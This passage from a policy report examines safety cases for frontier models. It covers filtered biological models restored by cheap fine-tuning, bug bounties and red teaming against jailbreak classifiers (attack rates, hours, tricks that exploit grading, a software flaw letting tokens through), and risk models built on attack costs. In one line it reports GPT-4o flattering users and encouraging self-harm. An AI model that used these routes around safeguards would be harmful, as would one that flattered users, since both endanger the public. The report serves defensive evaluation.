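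After less than an hour of fine-tuning on one high-end processor, the model predicted sequences from viruses closely related to those in the fine-tuning data about as well as it predicted harmless DNA. For more distant relatives, a much longer run partly improved predictions in one family of viruses and did not significantly improve them in another.

Fine-tuning also improved the model's predictions of the effects of mutations in human viruses. After 29 processor-hours, the average correlation between its ranking of mutations and laboratory measurements rose from 0.034 to 0.164, where 1 would be perfect agreement. But the researchers got almost the same result, 0.159, from the original model by analysing its internal activity instead of its normal output. So part of this ability had survived the filtering, even though the initial score was low.

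Wei and colleagues call the correlations modest and the altered model's abilities limited, and they do not claim that it is a real-world threat. They compared it with a different model, ESM-2, which its developers had trained on protein data that included viruses. According to Maiwald and colleagues, ESM-2 does relatively poorly on viral proteins, so matching it is not a high standard.

Neither study had an Evo 2 trained on the full data as a control, so neither could show how much ability the filter had removed. Maiwald and colleagues, several of whom work at AISI, included such a control in their study of a different model. They trained ESM-2 protein models from scratch, with and without viral proteins in the training data, in sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

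The filtering made the models worse at viral proteins, with a larger effect in larger models, and left their performance on other proteins almost unchanged. From the smallest size to the largest, the unfiltered models became much better at predicting the effects of mutations in viral proteins. The filtered models made only 36% of that improvement, but 99% of the corresponding improvement for non-viral proteins.

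Fine-tuning on the removed proteins undid the effect. Even the largest filtered model matched its unfiltered counterpart after less than $80 of computing. Recovery cost more in larger models, and Maiwald and colleagues think the cost could become a substantial obstacle at much greater sizes. Their figure excludes the cost of finding the data, but they argue that most of the relevant sequences are public.

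The computing is similarly cheap for language models. Maiwald and colleagues estimate that reversing the filter in O'Brien and colleagues' model would cost less than $100 in computing for someone who already had a suitable dataset, though some attackers may lack the skill. Their study is about removal, but they conclude that developers may have to control access to the models or to the data.

The skill needed to remove safeguards from open biological models may be falling. GovAI's *Coding Agents Are Changing the Biosecurity Risk Landscape* lists such removal among the ways language models can add to the risk. It describes filtering as slowing or deterring attackers without blocking them.

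Legitimate users of Evo 2 also rely on retraining it. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review published a year after the release, lists among the project's notable successes a working virus that infects bacteria and was designed with the help of fine-tuning. Making fine-tuning impossible would also have prevented that work.

### Open-weight releases in 2026

In August 2026, Meta released Muse Glimmer, a 30-billion-parameter model, under a licence that lets anyone modify it. Its model card, *Muse Glimmer 30B*, rates chemical and biological risks as moderate or lower, and also covers cybersecurity and loss of control. The chemical and biological rating is closer to a claim that the model lacks dangerous abilities than to a comparison with rival models. But it can support that claim only if testers removed the model's refusals and tried to retrain it before rating it.

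Meta first offered the larger Muse Spark only as a hosted model, and its safety argument varied by risk. The *Muse Spark Safety and Preparedness Report* compares the model with Meta's risk thresholds and with other models of comparable ability. For biological and chemical weapons, Meta pointed to strong refusals, which it attributed to filtered data, safety training and guardrails around the model. For cybersecurity and loss of control, Meta argued that the model lacked the necessary abilities.

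Constellation Research's *Meta releases open weight Muse Glimmer model with open Muse Spark 1.2* reports that Meta intends to publish an open-weight version of Muse Spark 1.2. The refusals and guardrails would not prevent misuse once the weights were public, so Meta would need a different safety argument about biological and chemical weapons.

Mistral, a French developer, appears to have taken another approach with Mistral Medium 3.5, making the organisations that deploy the model primarily responsible for safety measures because its weights are open. This reading of the model card comes from *Deployer Responsibility for Downstream Safety* by ConductAtlas, which tracks companies' terms and policies and labels the reading an inference held with medium confidence.

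If the reading is right, that passage assigns responsibility but does not argue that the model is safe. It makes no claim about what the model cannot do or how it compares with others. The arrangement can work when a company builds a product on the model and adds its own classifiers. It does not protect against someone who downloads the weights to misuse the model, because that person is also the deployer.

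### When a claim turns out to be wrong

A developer that finds a mistake in its safety case after publishing the weights can correct the document and warn people, but it cannot withdraw the model. For example, if OpenAI overestimated what its rivals' models could do, whatever extra help gpt-oss gives will remain available, and the claim that gpt-oss adds little will become true only when other open models catch up.

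Attackers can also still try the approaches that Wallace and colleagues left untested, such as using better tools or combining gpt-oss with other models. If a later test finds a dangerous ability, developers can use that result when deciding on the next release, but they cannot take back a model they have already released.

Delaying the release of weights is the main way to reduce this risk. Z.AI's staged release of GLM-5.3 gave the company time to learn from vetted partners and hosted users while it could still hold the weights back. Waiting holds up researchers and businesses that want the model, but waiting too long is easier to correct than publishing too early, because a developer can't recall published weights.

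Wallace and colleagues expect it to become harder to claim that a model lacks dangerous abilities, because even small open models may reach High capability if AI continues to improve at a similar pace. They call for methods that prevent users from tuning a model for particular tasks, and for investment in defences outside the model that would make society more resilient to biological and cyber threats.

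## Red teaming and bug bounties as proof that access is controlled

Developers usually test an access claim by asking people to get past the safeguards, either by hiring a red team or by offering a bounty to outsiders. If nobody gets through, the two kinds of test support different conclusions.

### Who tries, and what counts as success

A developer that hires a red team picks the members and counts their hours. If the team finds no universal jailbreak, the developer knows roughly how much skilled work went into the search and can argue that finding one would take more work than that. The argument covers only the methods the team thought of, and the members of a small team may share the same blind spots.

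A bounty reaches more people with more varied methods than red teaming does, but the developer usually knows less about how hard they tried. Some participants lose interest after a few minutes. Others may find a jailbreak and keep it, because they want to use it or can sell it for more than the bounty pays. So "no universal jailbreak found" means only that no participant reported one. To use this result as evidence of how hard a jailbreak is to find, the developer also has to estimate how much effort participants made, for instance from usage logs.

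The result of a bug bounty depends on how its rules define success. OpenAI's *GPT-5 Bio Bug Bounty Program* (2025) offered $25,000 for one prompt that made the model answer ten biology and chemistry questions from a new conversation without setting off the moderation system. It offered $10,000 to the first team to get all ten answered with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the list to five biology questions and kept the top prize at $25,000. Someone misusing the model has no reason to stick to one prompt, so the top prize could go unclaimed even if a few prompts together drew out every answer.

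Anthropic looks for a jailbreak strategy that works across its forbidden questions, and it grades the answers for detail. For *Constitutional Classifiers*, its researchers put each question to a version of the model without refusal training and listed the details that kept appearing in its answers. Another model then checked how many of those details were in each answer a tester obtained. An answer counted as a success if it scored at least half as high as the unguarded model's average. Half the details might be useless to a novice, who cannot tell what is missing, but enough for someone with laboratory training.

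### A clean result, then a broken one

Anthropic's first large test of these classifiers was a two-month bug bounty run through HackerOne. Anthropic invited 405 of 800 applicants, who included professors, experienced red teamers and newcomers. It counted 183 as active, meaning they sent at least 15 queries and the classifiers blocked them at least three times. From usage logs, the researchers estimated that the testers spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The commonly quoted figure of "over 3,000 hours" reflects the low end of that range. The researchers calibrated the estimate with testers' self-reported hours, so it may still be too high.

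Testers could earn up to $15,000 per report for getting Claude 3.5 Sonnet to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They knew how the system worked, and after a first submission they learned which answers had passed and could try again. None of their 113 reports answered all ten questions, even when answers needed only half the detail of the unguarded model's. When the researchers required full detail, the best tester's reports together answered six.

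Some questions were better defended than others. More than 30 reports answered the easiest one at half detail, while only four answered the hardest. An overall result of "no universal jailbreak" can therefore be true even when dozens of people got past the defences on one question, so the developer has to know whether a misuser would need that answer.

In the strongest reports, testers mostly exploited the grading. They reworded questions until the questions looked harmless, or produced very long answers that collected points through volume. The researchers concluded that many high-scoring answers were much less useful than they looked. One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak, but it relied on an error in the surrounding software that let up to 128 tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer. The researchers did not count this against the classifiers,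 but a safety case has to include it because a misuser could exploit the error regardless of which component failed.

The prototype was also too strict to deploy, since it refused about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai. Anthropic then built an updated version and tested it on 10,000 synthetic attacks. It reports that 86% succeeded against Claude alone and 4.4% against Claude with the new classifiers. Refusals of ordinary traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points, which was not statistically significant, and running costs rose by 23.7%. But the test used a fixed set of attacks, while a real attacker can work out why a prompt failed and try something else, and does not need a high success rate if they can keep trying.

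In February 2025, Anthropic opened a demonstration of the system to the public for a week and challenged people to make it answer eight questions about chemical weapons. The 339 participants made more than 300,000 attempts and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody got it to answer all eight questions in the first five days, but four teams did after that. One used a universal jailbreak, another used a method that Anthropic judged borderline, and the other two used different methods for different questions. Anthropic paid the four teams $55,000 in total.

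The winners had advantages that a real misuser would lack. They learned at once from an automatic grader whether an answer was detailed enough, whereas a misuser would have to follow the instructions to find out. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, though in deployment it would have tried to patch them. On the other hand, the public had only a week to attack the system, and Anthropic didn't announce the prizes until two days after the start.

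According to Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), each winner needed at least 33 hours, and the average was 50. Even after getting seven answers, nobody got the eighth in less than three more hours, so applying a universal jailbreak to a new question still took skill and feedback. The winning answers usually contained fewer details than the unguarded model's, but on the second question they scored 4.8 on average against the unguarded model's 4.4. Anthropic points out that participants moved on as soon as an answer passed, so the scores do not show how much detail they could have got.

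### How little a clean result excludes

The prototype's clean record does not rule out a low success rate. If each of the 183 testers independently has the same chance *p* of finding a universal jailbreak, the chance that they all fail is (1 − *p*)^183. This falls to 5% when *p* is about 1.6%, so the record is compatible, at the usual 95% confidence level, with any success rate up to about 1.6% per tester. At a rate of 1.6%, about 16 out of a thousand people of similar skill would succeed.

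In the public challenge, one of the 339 participating teams found a universal jailbreak within a week, a rate of about 0.3%. If each of the prototype's 183 testers had had the same chance of success, there would still have been about a 58% chance that all of them failed. To lower the upper bound on the success rate to one in 339, Anthropic would have needed about 1,000 testers with no successes.

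This is only an illustration, because the systems, questions and rules differed. Anthropic also counted participants differently. Its 339 participants had all got past the first question, so the success rate among everyone who tried was lower than one in 339.

The assumption that testers are interchangeable is doubtful too. The estimated hours average about 26 per tester for the prototype and 11 for the public challenge, both less than the 33 hours the fastest winner needed. Many participants probably stopped long before they had a realistic chance, so a large headcount can make a search look more thorough than it was. A few persistent experts may matter more than hundreds of casual entrants.

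### The system of January 2026

Anthropic's researchers later found two weaknesses in using separate classifiers for questions and answers. An attacker could scatter a harmful request through harmless material, or get the model to disguise its answer so that it looked harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* describes three successive redesigns. The first replaces the two classifiers with one that reads the answer together with the question. The second adds an initial classifier that uses less compute and passes on only suspicious exchanges. The third does this initial screening with a detector that reads the model's internal activity and uses very little compute.

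The researchers tested each version with a bug bounty that used eight questions. They called an attack high-risk if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions with half as much detail as the unguarded model gives.

| Version | Attempts | High-risk attacks | Per 100,000 attempts | Attacks that answered all eight questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate classifiers | 695,000 | 13 | 1.9 | Four, at half detail |
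| One classifier for both sides | 226,000 | 2 | 0.9 | One, at half detail |
| Two stages | 569,000 | 5 | 0.9 | None at full detail |
| Two stages with internal detector | 198,000 | 1 | 0.5 | None at half detail |

The four universal attacks on the separate classifiers took an average of 27 hours to find, while the one on the first redesign took 100. Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final version, which also needed much less computing than its predecessors. Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computing for Claude Opus 4, and in a month-long trial on real traffic, it flagged 0.05% of queries. This matters for the safety case because a company is under less pressure to loosen a safeguard that uses little computing and rarely annoys customers.

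The trend in the table is encouraging, but there were too few successful attacks to rank the versions reliably. If the final version were only as robust as the plain two-stage one, and each attempt had the same small chance of success, testers would still have found at most one high-risk attack about 48% of the time. If it were only as robust as the original design, this would have happened about 12% of the time. Before testing the last two versions, Anthropic also changed half the questions, raised the top prize to $35,000 and gave testers sample questions with their grading rubrics, so the versions were not all tested under the same conditions.

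According to a footnote in the paper, expert red teamers working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks for the plain two-stage system, using automated tools and substantial effort. Bounty hunters had made 569,000 attempts without finding one that gave full detail. A developer who relied on the bounty alone would have overestimated how hard the system was to jailbreak.

### What experts can do in a day

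The UK AI Security Institute employs specialists in such attacks and records how long the attacks take. According to its *Frontier AI Trends Report*, its red team has found a universal jailbreak for every system it has tested. These jailbreaks extracted forbidden answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model without safeguards, so it is hard to rely on jailbreaks making the answers worse.

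The institute's figures also show that safeguards can improve a lot. It compared two leading systems, released six months apart, on requests about biological misuse. An expert needed ten minutes to find and apply a publicly known jailbreak to the first system. The second took more than seven hours and required a new jailbreak. The institute expects that a novice would take far longer. It also cautions that even when a model answers such a request, the answer may be wrong or a novice may be unable to use it.

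Most of this progress has been in biology, where developers have concentrated their defences. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies (2025), who leads the institute's red team, contrasted five hours to jailbreak a model for biological misuse with ten minutes for other harmful content. He also found open-weight models about 15 times easier to break than hosted ones. The institute found almost no relationship between how capable a model is and how well it resists attack. It attributes the differences mainly to how much effort each company puts into its defences, so a good result for one model is weak evidence about the next.

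In 2026 the institute tested OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute's researchers took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had supplied, including multi-step agentic tasks. That is longer than the ten minutes Davies gave for harmful content outside biology, though the tests differed.

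The seven hours of expert work are easier to interpret than a bounty that nobody wins, because the institute knows who did the work and the search succeeded. How much of a barrier seven hours is depends on the attacker. A novice working alone may not be able to do the same work, but if an expert publishes the jailbreak, the novice can use it with almost no effort. Automated attacks have since got past deployed classifiers as well, and in February 2026 the UK AI Security Institute announced one that produces universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems.

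### Anthropic's case for its safeguards

Anthropic's May 2025 report is a real example of the access argument that Clymer and colleagues laid out for a hypothetical developer. The company's rules for severe risks require "AI Safety Level 3" (ASL-3) protections once it cannot rule out that a model would significantly help people with a basic scientific background obtain or use weapons of mass destruction. Under the rules, these protections must make the company "robust to persistent attempts to misuse" the model, and Anthropic argues in the report that they do.

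Anthropic interprets the requirement as a commitment to identify the most likely paths to harm and put significant obstacles in the way. It considers a numerical risk target unworkable because nobody has solid statistics on AI-assisted weapons. Its objective is weaker than the threshold T in Clymer and colleagues' template, because a reviewer can check a calculation against a number but must use judgment to decide whether an obstacle is "significant".

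Anthropic then describes the misuser it has in mind. This person lacks expertise and needs reliable help with dozens of questions over weeks or months, and therefore needs a universal jailbreak that leaves the model's answers accurate and detailed. The defences address this person in layers:

- The model's training leads it to refuse harmful requests.
- Classifiers check questions and answers as they pass, and can block them.
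- Slower, more powerful classifiers search past conversations for jailbreaks that got through.
- Staff vet organisations that need a version without the classifiers for legitimate work.
- A bounty pays up to $26,000 for a universal jailbreak.
- Contractors watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks and stolen credentials.

An experiment in the classifier paper suggests that classifiers stop many more attacks than refusal training does. On a sample of prompts from the prototype's bounty, about 16% of attacks succeeded against a model with no safety training and 14% against one that had learned to refuse. An input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding an output classifier reduced it to 0.5%.

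The evidence in the report comes mostly from the public challenge, which did not test the classifiers Anthropic was about to deploy. To link that evidence to the new classifiers, the company ran automated tests on them. They blocked 98.3% of the successful attacks saved from an earlier bounty, compared with 93.1% for the system that had withstood thousands of hours of red teaming. They also blocked 99.7% of about 10,000 test examples, which Anthropic made by applying known jailbreak methods to 25 biology questions.

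It is reasonable to infer that a system that blocks more of the old attacks should be at least as hard to break, but this is weak proof because testers had designed those attacks against a different system and had not yet searched for the new one's own flaws. Anthropic concedes that the deployed classifiers are smaller and have a lower target for false alarms, so they may be less robust than the tested ones. Before the report came out, its bounty and other red teaming had found a few potentially effective jailbreaks, and Anthropic says it had effective remedies for all of them.

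Anthropic also ran a small trial to test how much a jailbreak helps a novice. It asked 24 people with scientific backgrounds but no biology experience, in three groups of eight, to plan how to acquire an infectious virus. One group had only the internet, another had an unguarded model, and the third had a guarded model with a tool that applied an expert's jailbreak. Biosecurity experts graded the plans. The unguarded model helped significantly, but the jailbroken one gave no significant advantage over the internet, even though its users had an extra day because of technical problems.

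This is the kind of evidence an access claim needs, since it measures the help that gets through. But with groups of eight, only large effects are detectable, and Anthropic warns against assuming that other jailbreaks degrade the answers as much. Its later measurements support the warning. On a test of graduate-level science, Claude Opus 4 scored 74% normally, 32% under one attack and 49% under another. Somebody may find an attack that reduces accuracy even less.

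Anthropic concludes from this evidence that effective universal jailbreaks will be publicly available on at most one day in every five to ten. It considers other routes to misuse unlikely, including finding a private jailbreak, buying one, abusing a trusted account or stealing the weights. Anthropic based its forecast of jailbreak availability on how hard jailbreaks are to find and how fast it can respond, without a formal calculation.

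One day in ten is about three days a month. Whether that is rare enough depends on how a misuser would use those days. Someone who needs advice every time an experiment fails would lose the model's help for most of the project, but someone who could ask all their questions in an afternoon and work from the saved answers for months would need only one such day. Anthropic says it cannot be confident about how likely the second case is and leaves it out of its main analysis, though it believes the safeguards reduce that risk too. Clymer and colleagues' template has the same weakness.

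### How far patching and monitoring go

Despite this record of broken safeguards, defenders of access controls have a good argument that a safeguard can be adequate if it fails only rarely and briefly, because the host can watch for attacks and patch weaknesses.

Anthropic used about 16,000 prompts from its earlier red teaming to test how well repairs work. It had a language model write variations on the attacks in the earlier half, then retrained the classifier on those variations. The success rate of attacks in the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Building the new classifier took 30 to 40 minutes and checking it took another hour or two, but deploying it could take days. The false alarm rate on a set of difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

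The result shows that a repair can stop more than the exact attacks testers reported. It probably overstates the method's effectiveness somewhat, because both halves came from the same bounty and the later attacks may have been variations on the earlier ones. A new kind of attack could require more than retraining. Anthropic redesigned its system because scattered and disguised requests got past its separate classifiers. The company's plan allows one to ten days for ordinary fixes and weeks to months for fundamental ones.

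A host also has to know about a jailbreak before it can patch it, and bounties give people who find one a reason to report it. Anthropic calculates that its top prize of $26,000 amounts to $520 an hour if a skilled person needs 50 hours. But most participants win nothing. Across everyone who took part in the public challenge, the $55,000 in prizes came to about $15 an hour. Anthropic now pays up to $35,000, and OpenAI's *Bio Bug Bounty* (2026) doubled the reward to $50,000 in July 2026, when the company turned its GPT-5.5 bounty into an ongoing private programme for GPT-5.6 and later models.

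Someone who wants to use the jailbreak will not report it for money. Anthropic relies on monitoring to catch such people, and it tests that monitoring by running its detection software on the bounty hunters' traffic. The test is well designed because Anthropic knows these users are attacking and can count how many the software catches. The published report, from which Anthropic removed sensitive material, gives no detection rate, so readers cannot tell how likely Anthropic would be to discover an attacker who keeps a jailbreak secret.

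Anthropic also lists developments that would weaken its argument, such as a market that pays more for jailbreaks than the bounty does, or too few active testers. If one of these materially affects the argument, a responsible officer must investigate and take corrective action within 30 days. The company also reassesses the whole argument at least once a year. It gives examples of specific responses, such as adding more powerful classifiers, but does not commit to them. A host can also suspend the model, as happened with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026.

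Patching works best against harm that requires weeks of continued help. It protects much less where a model working as an agent can do damage in one session, so a jailbreak that lasts two days could matter more for cyberattacks than for biology.

Patches also need testing. After the UK AI Security Institute broke GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards, OpenAI updated them several times, but a configuration problem in the deployed version prevented the institute from verifying how well the final system held up. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra*, which covers a later model, describes regression testing, in which the company retries jailbreaks from earlier testing periods to check that they no longer work. OpenAI also ran new automated attacks, and it claims that Astra resists jailbreaks significantly better than its predecessor. Regression tests are good evidence that old weaknesses have not come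 back, but only new attacks can reveal new weaknesses.

Outsiders can check little of this. Anthropic's *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program* (2026) gives testers free access to a copy of the newest model with its current classifiers, so they attack what customers use. But they must sign a non-disclosure agreement, and they need permission to publish the questions, details of the classifiers or any jailbreak, even one that Anthropic has fixed. OpenAI's non-disclosure agreement for GPT-5.5 covers all prompts, answers and findings. This secrecy keeps successful attacks from people who would misuse them, but it also lets the company decide how much of the evidence others see.

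## Turning attack costs into an estimate of risk

To estimate risk from the hours a red team needs to get past access controls, or from the training needed to restore removed knowledge, a developer also has to know how many people want a weapon and how long they will keep trying. A safeguard that takes seven hours of expert work to defeat might stop nearly all of these people or almost none. The AI Security Institute's *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* explains that developers need to connect a measure of safeguard strength to a level of risk before they can set a pass mark for it.

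Clymer and colleagues turn attack costs into an estimate of risk with a calculation they call an uplift model. The developer in their safety case compares this estimate with the threshold T.

### How delay lowers risk

The risk model measures the effort of an attack in time. A "willingness-to-pay" distribution describes how long different novices would work on an attempt before giving up. A time-cost curve gives the chance of success after a given amount of time. Experts draw one such curve for a world without the AI model and another for a world where it is available without safeguards. The red team's work provides the evasion-cost curve, which gives the time needed to get a given number of requests past the safeguards.

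Suppose that novices with the unguarded model would send *Q* requests a day. After *r* requests, they have spent *r*/*Q* days and have some chance of success, *U*. With safeguards in place, they need *E*(*r*) extra days to get the same answers, so they reach the same chance later. If *G* is the curve for the guarded model, then:

*G*(*r*/*Q* + *E*(*r*)) = *U*(*r*/*Q*)

In this model, safeguards lower risk only by causing delays that make some people run out of time. They don't make a novice's answers any worse.

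The yearly risk is the number of attempts, *a*, times the expected damage from a success, *D*, times the chance of success averaged over all novices. The uplift is this risk minus the risk in a world without the model. If *N* is the success curve in that world and *f*(*t*) describes how the novices' available time is distributed, then:

uplift = *aD* ∫ [*G*(*t*) − *N*(*t*)] *f*(*t*) d*t*

The published formula for the world without the model has *U* where, by the definitions, it should have *N*. This must be a mistake, because the formula as published would mean that a guarded model could never add to risk.

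### What experts have to supply

The red team supplies only *E*. Experts on the threat estimate the number of attempts, the damage, the time novices would spend and their chance of success without AI. They also use capability evaluations to estimate *U* and *Q*.

Clymer and colleagues list six assumptions behind the model. They say that some are false, but that a developer can make all of them err on the side of caution:

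- Nobody succeeds in less than two weeks.
- The number of attempts per year is fixed, and they are spread evenly over the year.
- Each attempt is independent of the others.
- The model affects risk only by changing how much time an attempt takes.
- Novices send the same requests, in the same order, as they would to an unguarded model.
- They send a fixed number of requests a day and would gain little from sending more.

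The assumption of a fixed number of attempts is doubtful because a capable model might tempt people who would otherwise never have tried. *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025) includes this effect in a scenario where AI coaching raises the share of science and engineering graduates who could make a virus in a laboratory from about 1% to 11%. The coaching also doubles the share of these graduates who would try in a given year, from 0.03 to 0.06 per million.

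Clymer and colleagues call their risk model a "toy model" with highly uncertain parameters. They think it is generally more helpful than having no model, but warn against trusting a safety case that is sensitive to the model's details. Cautious assumptions also have a drawback, since a model that repeatedly overstates the danger burdens companies for no benefit.

### Putting removal into the same calculation

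Clymer and colleagues apply the calculation only to safeguards around a hosted model, but it needs just one change to cover knowledge removal. Instead of spending time evading safeguards, the novice spends a period *C* restoring the knowledge before the model gives any useful answers. If *R* is the success curve for the model after removal, then:

*R*(*r*/*Q* + *C*) = *U*(*r*/*Q*)

The novice spends the effort *C* once, while the effort of evading a gate may rise with every request. A universal jailbreak makes the two more alike, because finding it takes one long search and using it takes little work per request.

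Relearning studies usually report tokens, training steps or the price of computing, so someone has to convert their results into the time a novice would need. Most of that time would probably go into finding suitable text and learning to fine-tune a model, and the studies did not measure how long those steps take. The developer also has to look for the easiest way to restore the ability. Tse and colleagues list model editing and merging with other models, along with fine-tuning, among the changes that a risk analysis of open weights has to cover.

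*C* is finite, however good the removal is. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues point out in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) that enough fine-tuning on enough data can undo any model's safeguards, so protection against tampering can only make undoing them "sufficiently onerous".

### A comparison with invented numbers

The following example uses invented numbers to show how the calculation compares a gate with removal. Each year, 100 novices attempt the same attack. Of these, 60 would work on it for up to one month, 30 for up to six and 10 for up to 24. One developer hosts a capable model behind a gate that takes three months to get past. Another publishes the weights of an equally capable model after removing knowledge that takes five months to restore. The table shows each novice's chance of success.

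| Time available | Novices | Without AI | Unguarded model | Gate costing 3 months | Removal costing 5 months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 60 | 0 | 0.1% | 0 | 0 |
| 6 months | 30 | 0.1% | 1% | 0.5% | 0.1% |
| 24 months | 10 | 1% | 3% | 2.8% | 2.6% |
| **Expected successes a year** | | **0.13** | **0.66** | **0.43** | **0.29** |

Novices with one month get no help from either protected model. Those with six months have three left after getting past the gate, and using an unguarded model for that time gives them a 0.5% chance of success. Restoring removed knowledge leaves them only one month, which gives them a 0.1% chance, no better than without AI. Novices with 24 months have plenty of time left in either case, so neither protection does much to stop them.

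Subtracting the 0.13 successes expected without AI gives an uplift of 0.53 for the unguarded model, 0.30 for the gate and 0.16 for removal. Removal looks better because it delays each novice two months longer than the gate does.

### When one person's solution reaches everyone

So far, the example has every novice pay the full cost of the attack. Now suppose that someone publishes a universal jailbreak, which anyone can use until the host patches it a month later. For that month, the gate might as well not exist. Zhu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities*, support this simplification, since they advise developers not to rely on jailbreaks making a model much less capable. The expected number of successes for the year is then:

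(11/12 × 0.43) + (1/12 × 0.66) ≈ 0.45

In the case of removal, suppose that a skilled group restores the knowledge and publishes the altered weights halfway through the year. Novices can then download a model that already has the dangerous ability. For that year, the expected number is:

(1/2 × 0.29) + (1/2 × 0.66) ≈ 0.48

In every later year it is 0.66, the same as for the unguarded model. The gate's figure goes back to 0.43, or 0.45 if someone publishes another jailbreak that lasts a month. So the order reverses, narrowly in the first year and by a wide margin afterwards.

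The original order depends on the assumption that attempts are independent, so every novice has to get past the protection alone. Once people can share a solution, how long a published solution keeps working matters much more than how many months a novice needs to find one. If the second developer could somehow withdraw the restored weights after a month, removal would come to 0.32 for the year and still be better than the gate. If the host could never patch the jailbreak, the gate would also be at 0.66.

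The host's advantage in the first year therefore depends on how fast it responds. If a jailbreak lasted a little over two months, the gate and removal would both come out at 0.48. Clymer and colleagues also assume a one-month response, but they call that figure arbitrary.

Casper and colleagues give an example of this difference. In April 2025, OpenAI updated its hosted model GPT-4o, but returned to an earlier version after outside testers found that the update flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month from Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

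People also share altered models on a large scale. In *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026), the research company 10a Labs counted 3,471 original models on Hugging Face whose makers had stripped out safety training. Others had repackaged each one 2.4 times on average, so deleting the original would not remove the copies. The count shows that a model with restored knowledge of pathogens would have ready channels for distribution, but not how likely anyone is to publish one, because removing refusals is easier than restoring missing knowledge.

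The reversal depends on somebody publishing the restored weights. Over five years, a gate that suffers a one-month jailbreak every year would allow about 2.2 expected successes. Removal would allow about 1.5 if nobody ever published a restored copy, and 3.1 if somebody did so halfway through the first year. On these numbers, removal is better if the chance of such publication is below about 48%. Someone who prefers open weights with removal to a hosted model is therefore predicting what other people will do with the weights, as well as making a claim about the model.

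Weighting each month by its risk also simplifies how attempts unfold. In Clymer and colleagues' simulation, attempts start at random times. When a universal jailbreak appears, a novice partway through an attempt keeps their progress and from then on advances as fast as they would with an unguarded model. Risk therefore rises gradually, and a jailbreak that lasts only a month may add less risk than the example suggests. It could also add more, because a novice can save the answers and keep using them after the patch. The simulation assumes that the jailbreak attracts no new attempts, which is least plausible if the jailbreak becomes widely known.

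### If the filtered model stays on the host's servers

The second developer could host its filtered model instead of publishing the weights. If it doesn't offer fine-tuning and nobody steals the weights, users cannot retrain the model, so they have no restored copy to publish. The calculation then no longer includes the rise to 0.66 in later years.

Users can still supply the missing knowledge by putting documents in the prompt. If finding and organising those documents also takes five months, the expected number of successes stays at 0.29. But people can share documents too. A well-organised public collection would reduce that time for everyone, and the host could not recall it. The host could block requests that use the documents, but its safety case would then depend on access controls as well as removal.

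If the host puts a gate around the filtered model, users with a universal jailbreak still have to supply the missing knowledge. During the month of the jailbreak, the expected number is therefore 0.29 a year instead of 0.66. In the other months, novices have to get past both protections, so the total for the year is no higher than 0.29, as long as no single trick defeats both.

If the host offers fine-tuning, a customer could restore the removed knowledge on the host's servers, but the host can withdraw the service and delete the altered model. Theft of the weights would bring back the risk posed by published copies.

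### What a reviewer can take from the result

The number of attempts and the damage are among the hardest inputs to estimate, but a reviewer who doubts those estimates can still use the model to compare protections. Both numbers multiply the estimated risk under every protection equally, so doubling either one doesn't change how the protections rank.

The comparison depends on how much time novices have. In the invented example, removal's initial advantage comes almost entirely from the 30 novices with six months. If they had 24 months, the expected numbers would be 1.12 for the gate and 1.04 for removal, and the gap would shrink from about a third to 7%. A reviewer should therefore ask for evidence about how long people persist with such projects, and check whether other plausible durations would change the conclusion.

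The absolute level of risk is much less certain. Righetti estimates that the yearly chance of an epidemic caused by a lone attacker would rise from 0.15% to 1.0% if AI could coach people through both the laboratory work and the planning. His 90% ranges overlap heavily, running from 0.02% to 1.4% without that help and from 0.15% to 13% with it. Six subject experts and five superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, reviewed his report and gave their own estimates. Their medians were 0.1% and 0.6%. This agreement is encouraging, but the reviewers had all read the same analysis, and their estimates don't replace data on actual attacks. With ranges this wide, a developer would find it hard to show that the risk is below a threshold such as 0.5% a year.

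Researchers have tested expert judgement on one of the inputs, how much a model helps novices. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 people to predict the results of the laboratory trial with 153 novices. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with language models would complete the core tasks, but only 5.2% did. The virologists were furthest off, with a median forecast of 40%.

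An error in this direction makes a safety case more cautious than it needs to be, but experts have also erred the other way. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, most participants expected AI to match a top team of virologists on a troubleshooting test only after 2030. OpenAI's o3 had done so by April 2025. A developer therefore can't assume that expert estimates will be cautious.

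The institute also asked its experts how much safeguards would help. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic was 0.3%, rising to 1.25% if AI enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. With the same AI capability, the estimate fell to 0.4% if governments required leading models to have closed weights and DNA suppliers to screen orders, and companies added protections against jailbreaks. The experts evidently think safeguards can reduce the risk a lot, but the combined figure doesn't show how much of the reduction comes from controlling access to the model.

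Reviewers should find out who supplied the estimates. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) describes a set of risk models for cyberattacks. Suitable experts were scarce, so human experts estimated AI's effect in only one of the models, and language models simulated the expert panels for the others.

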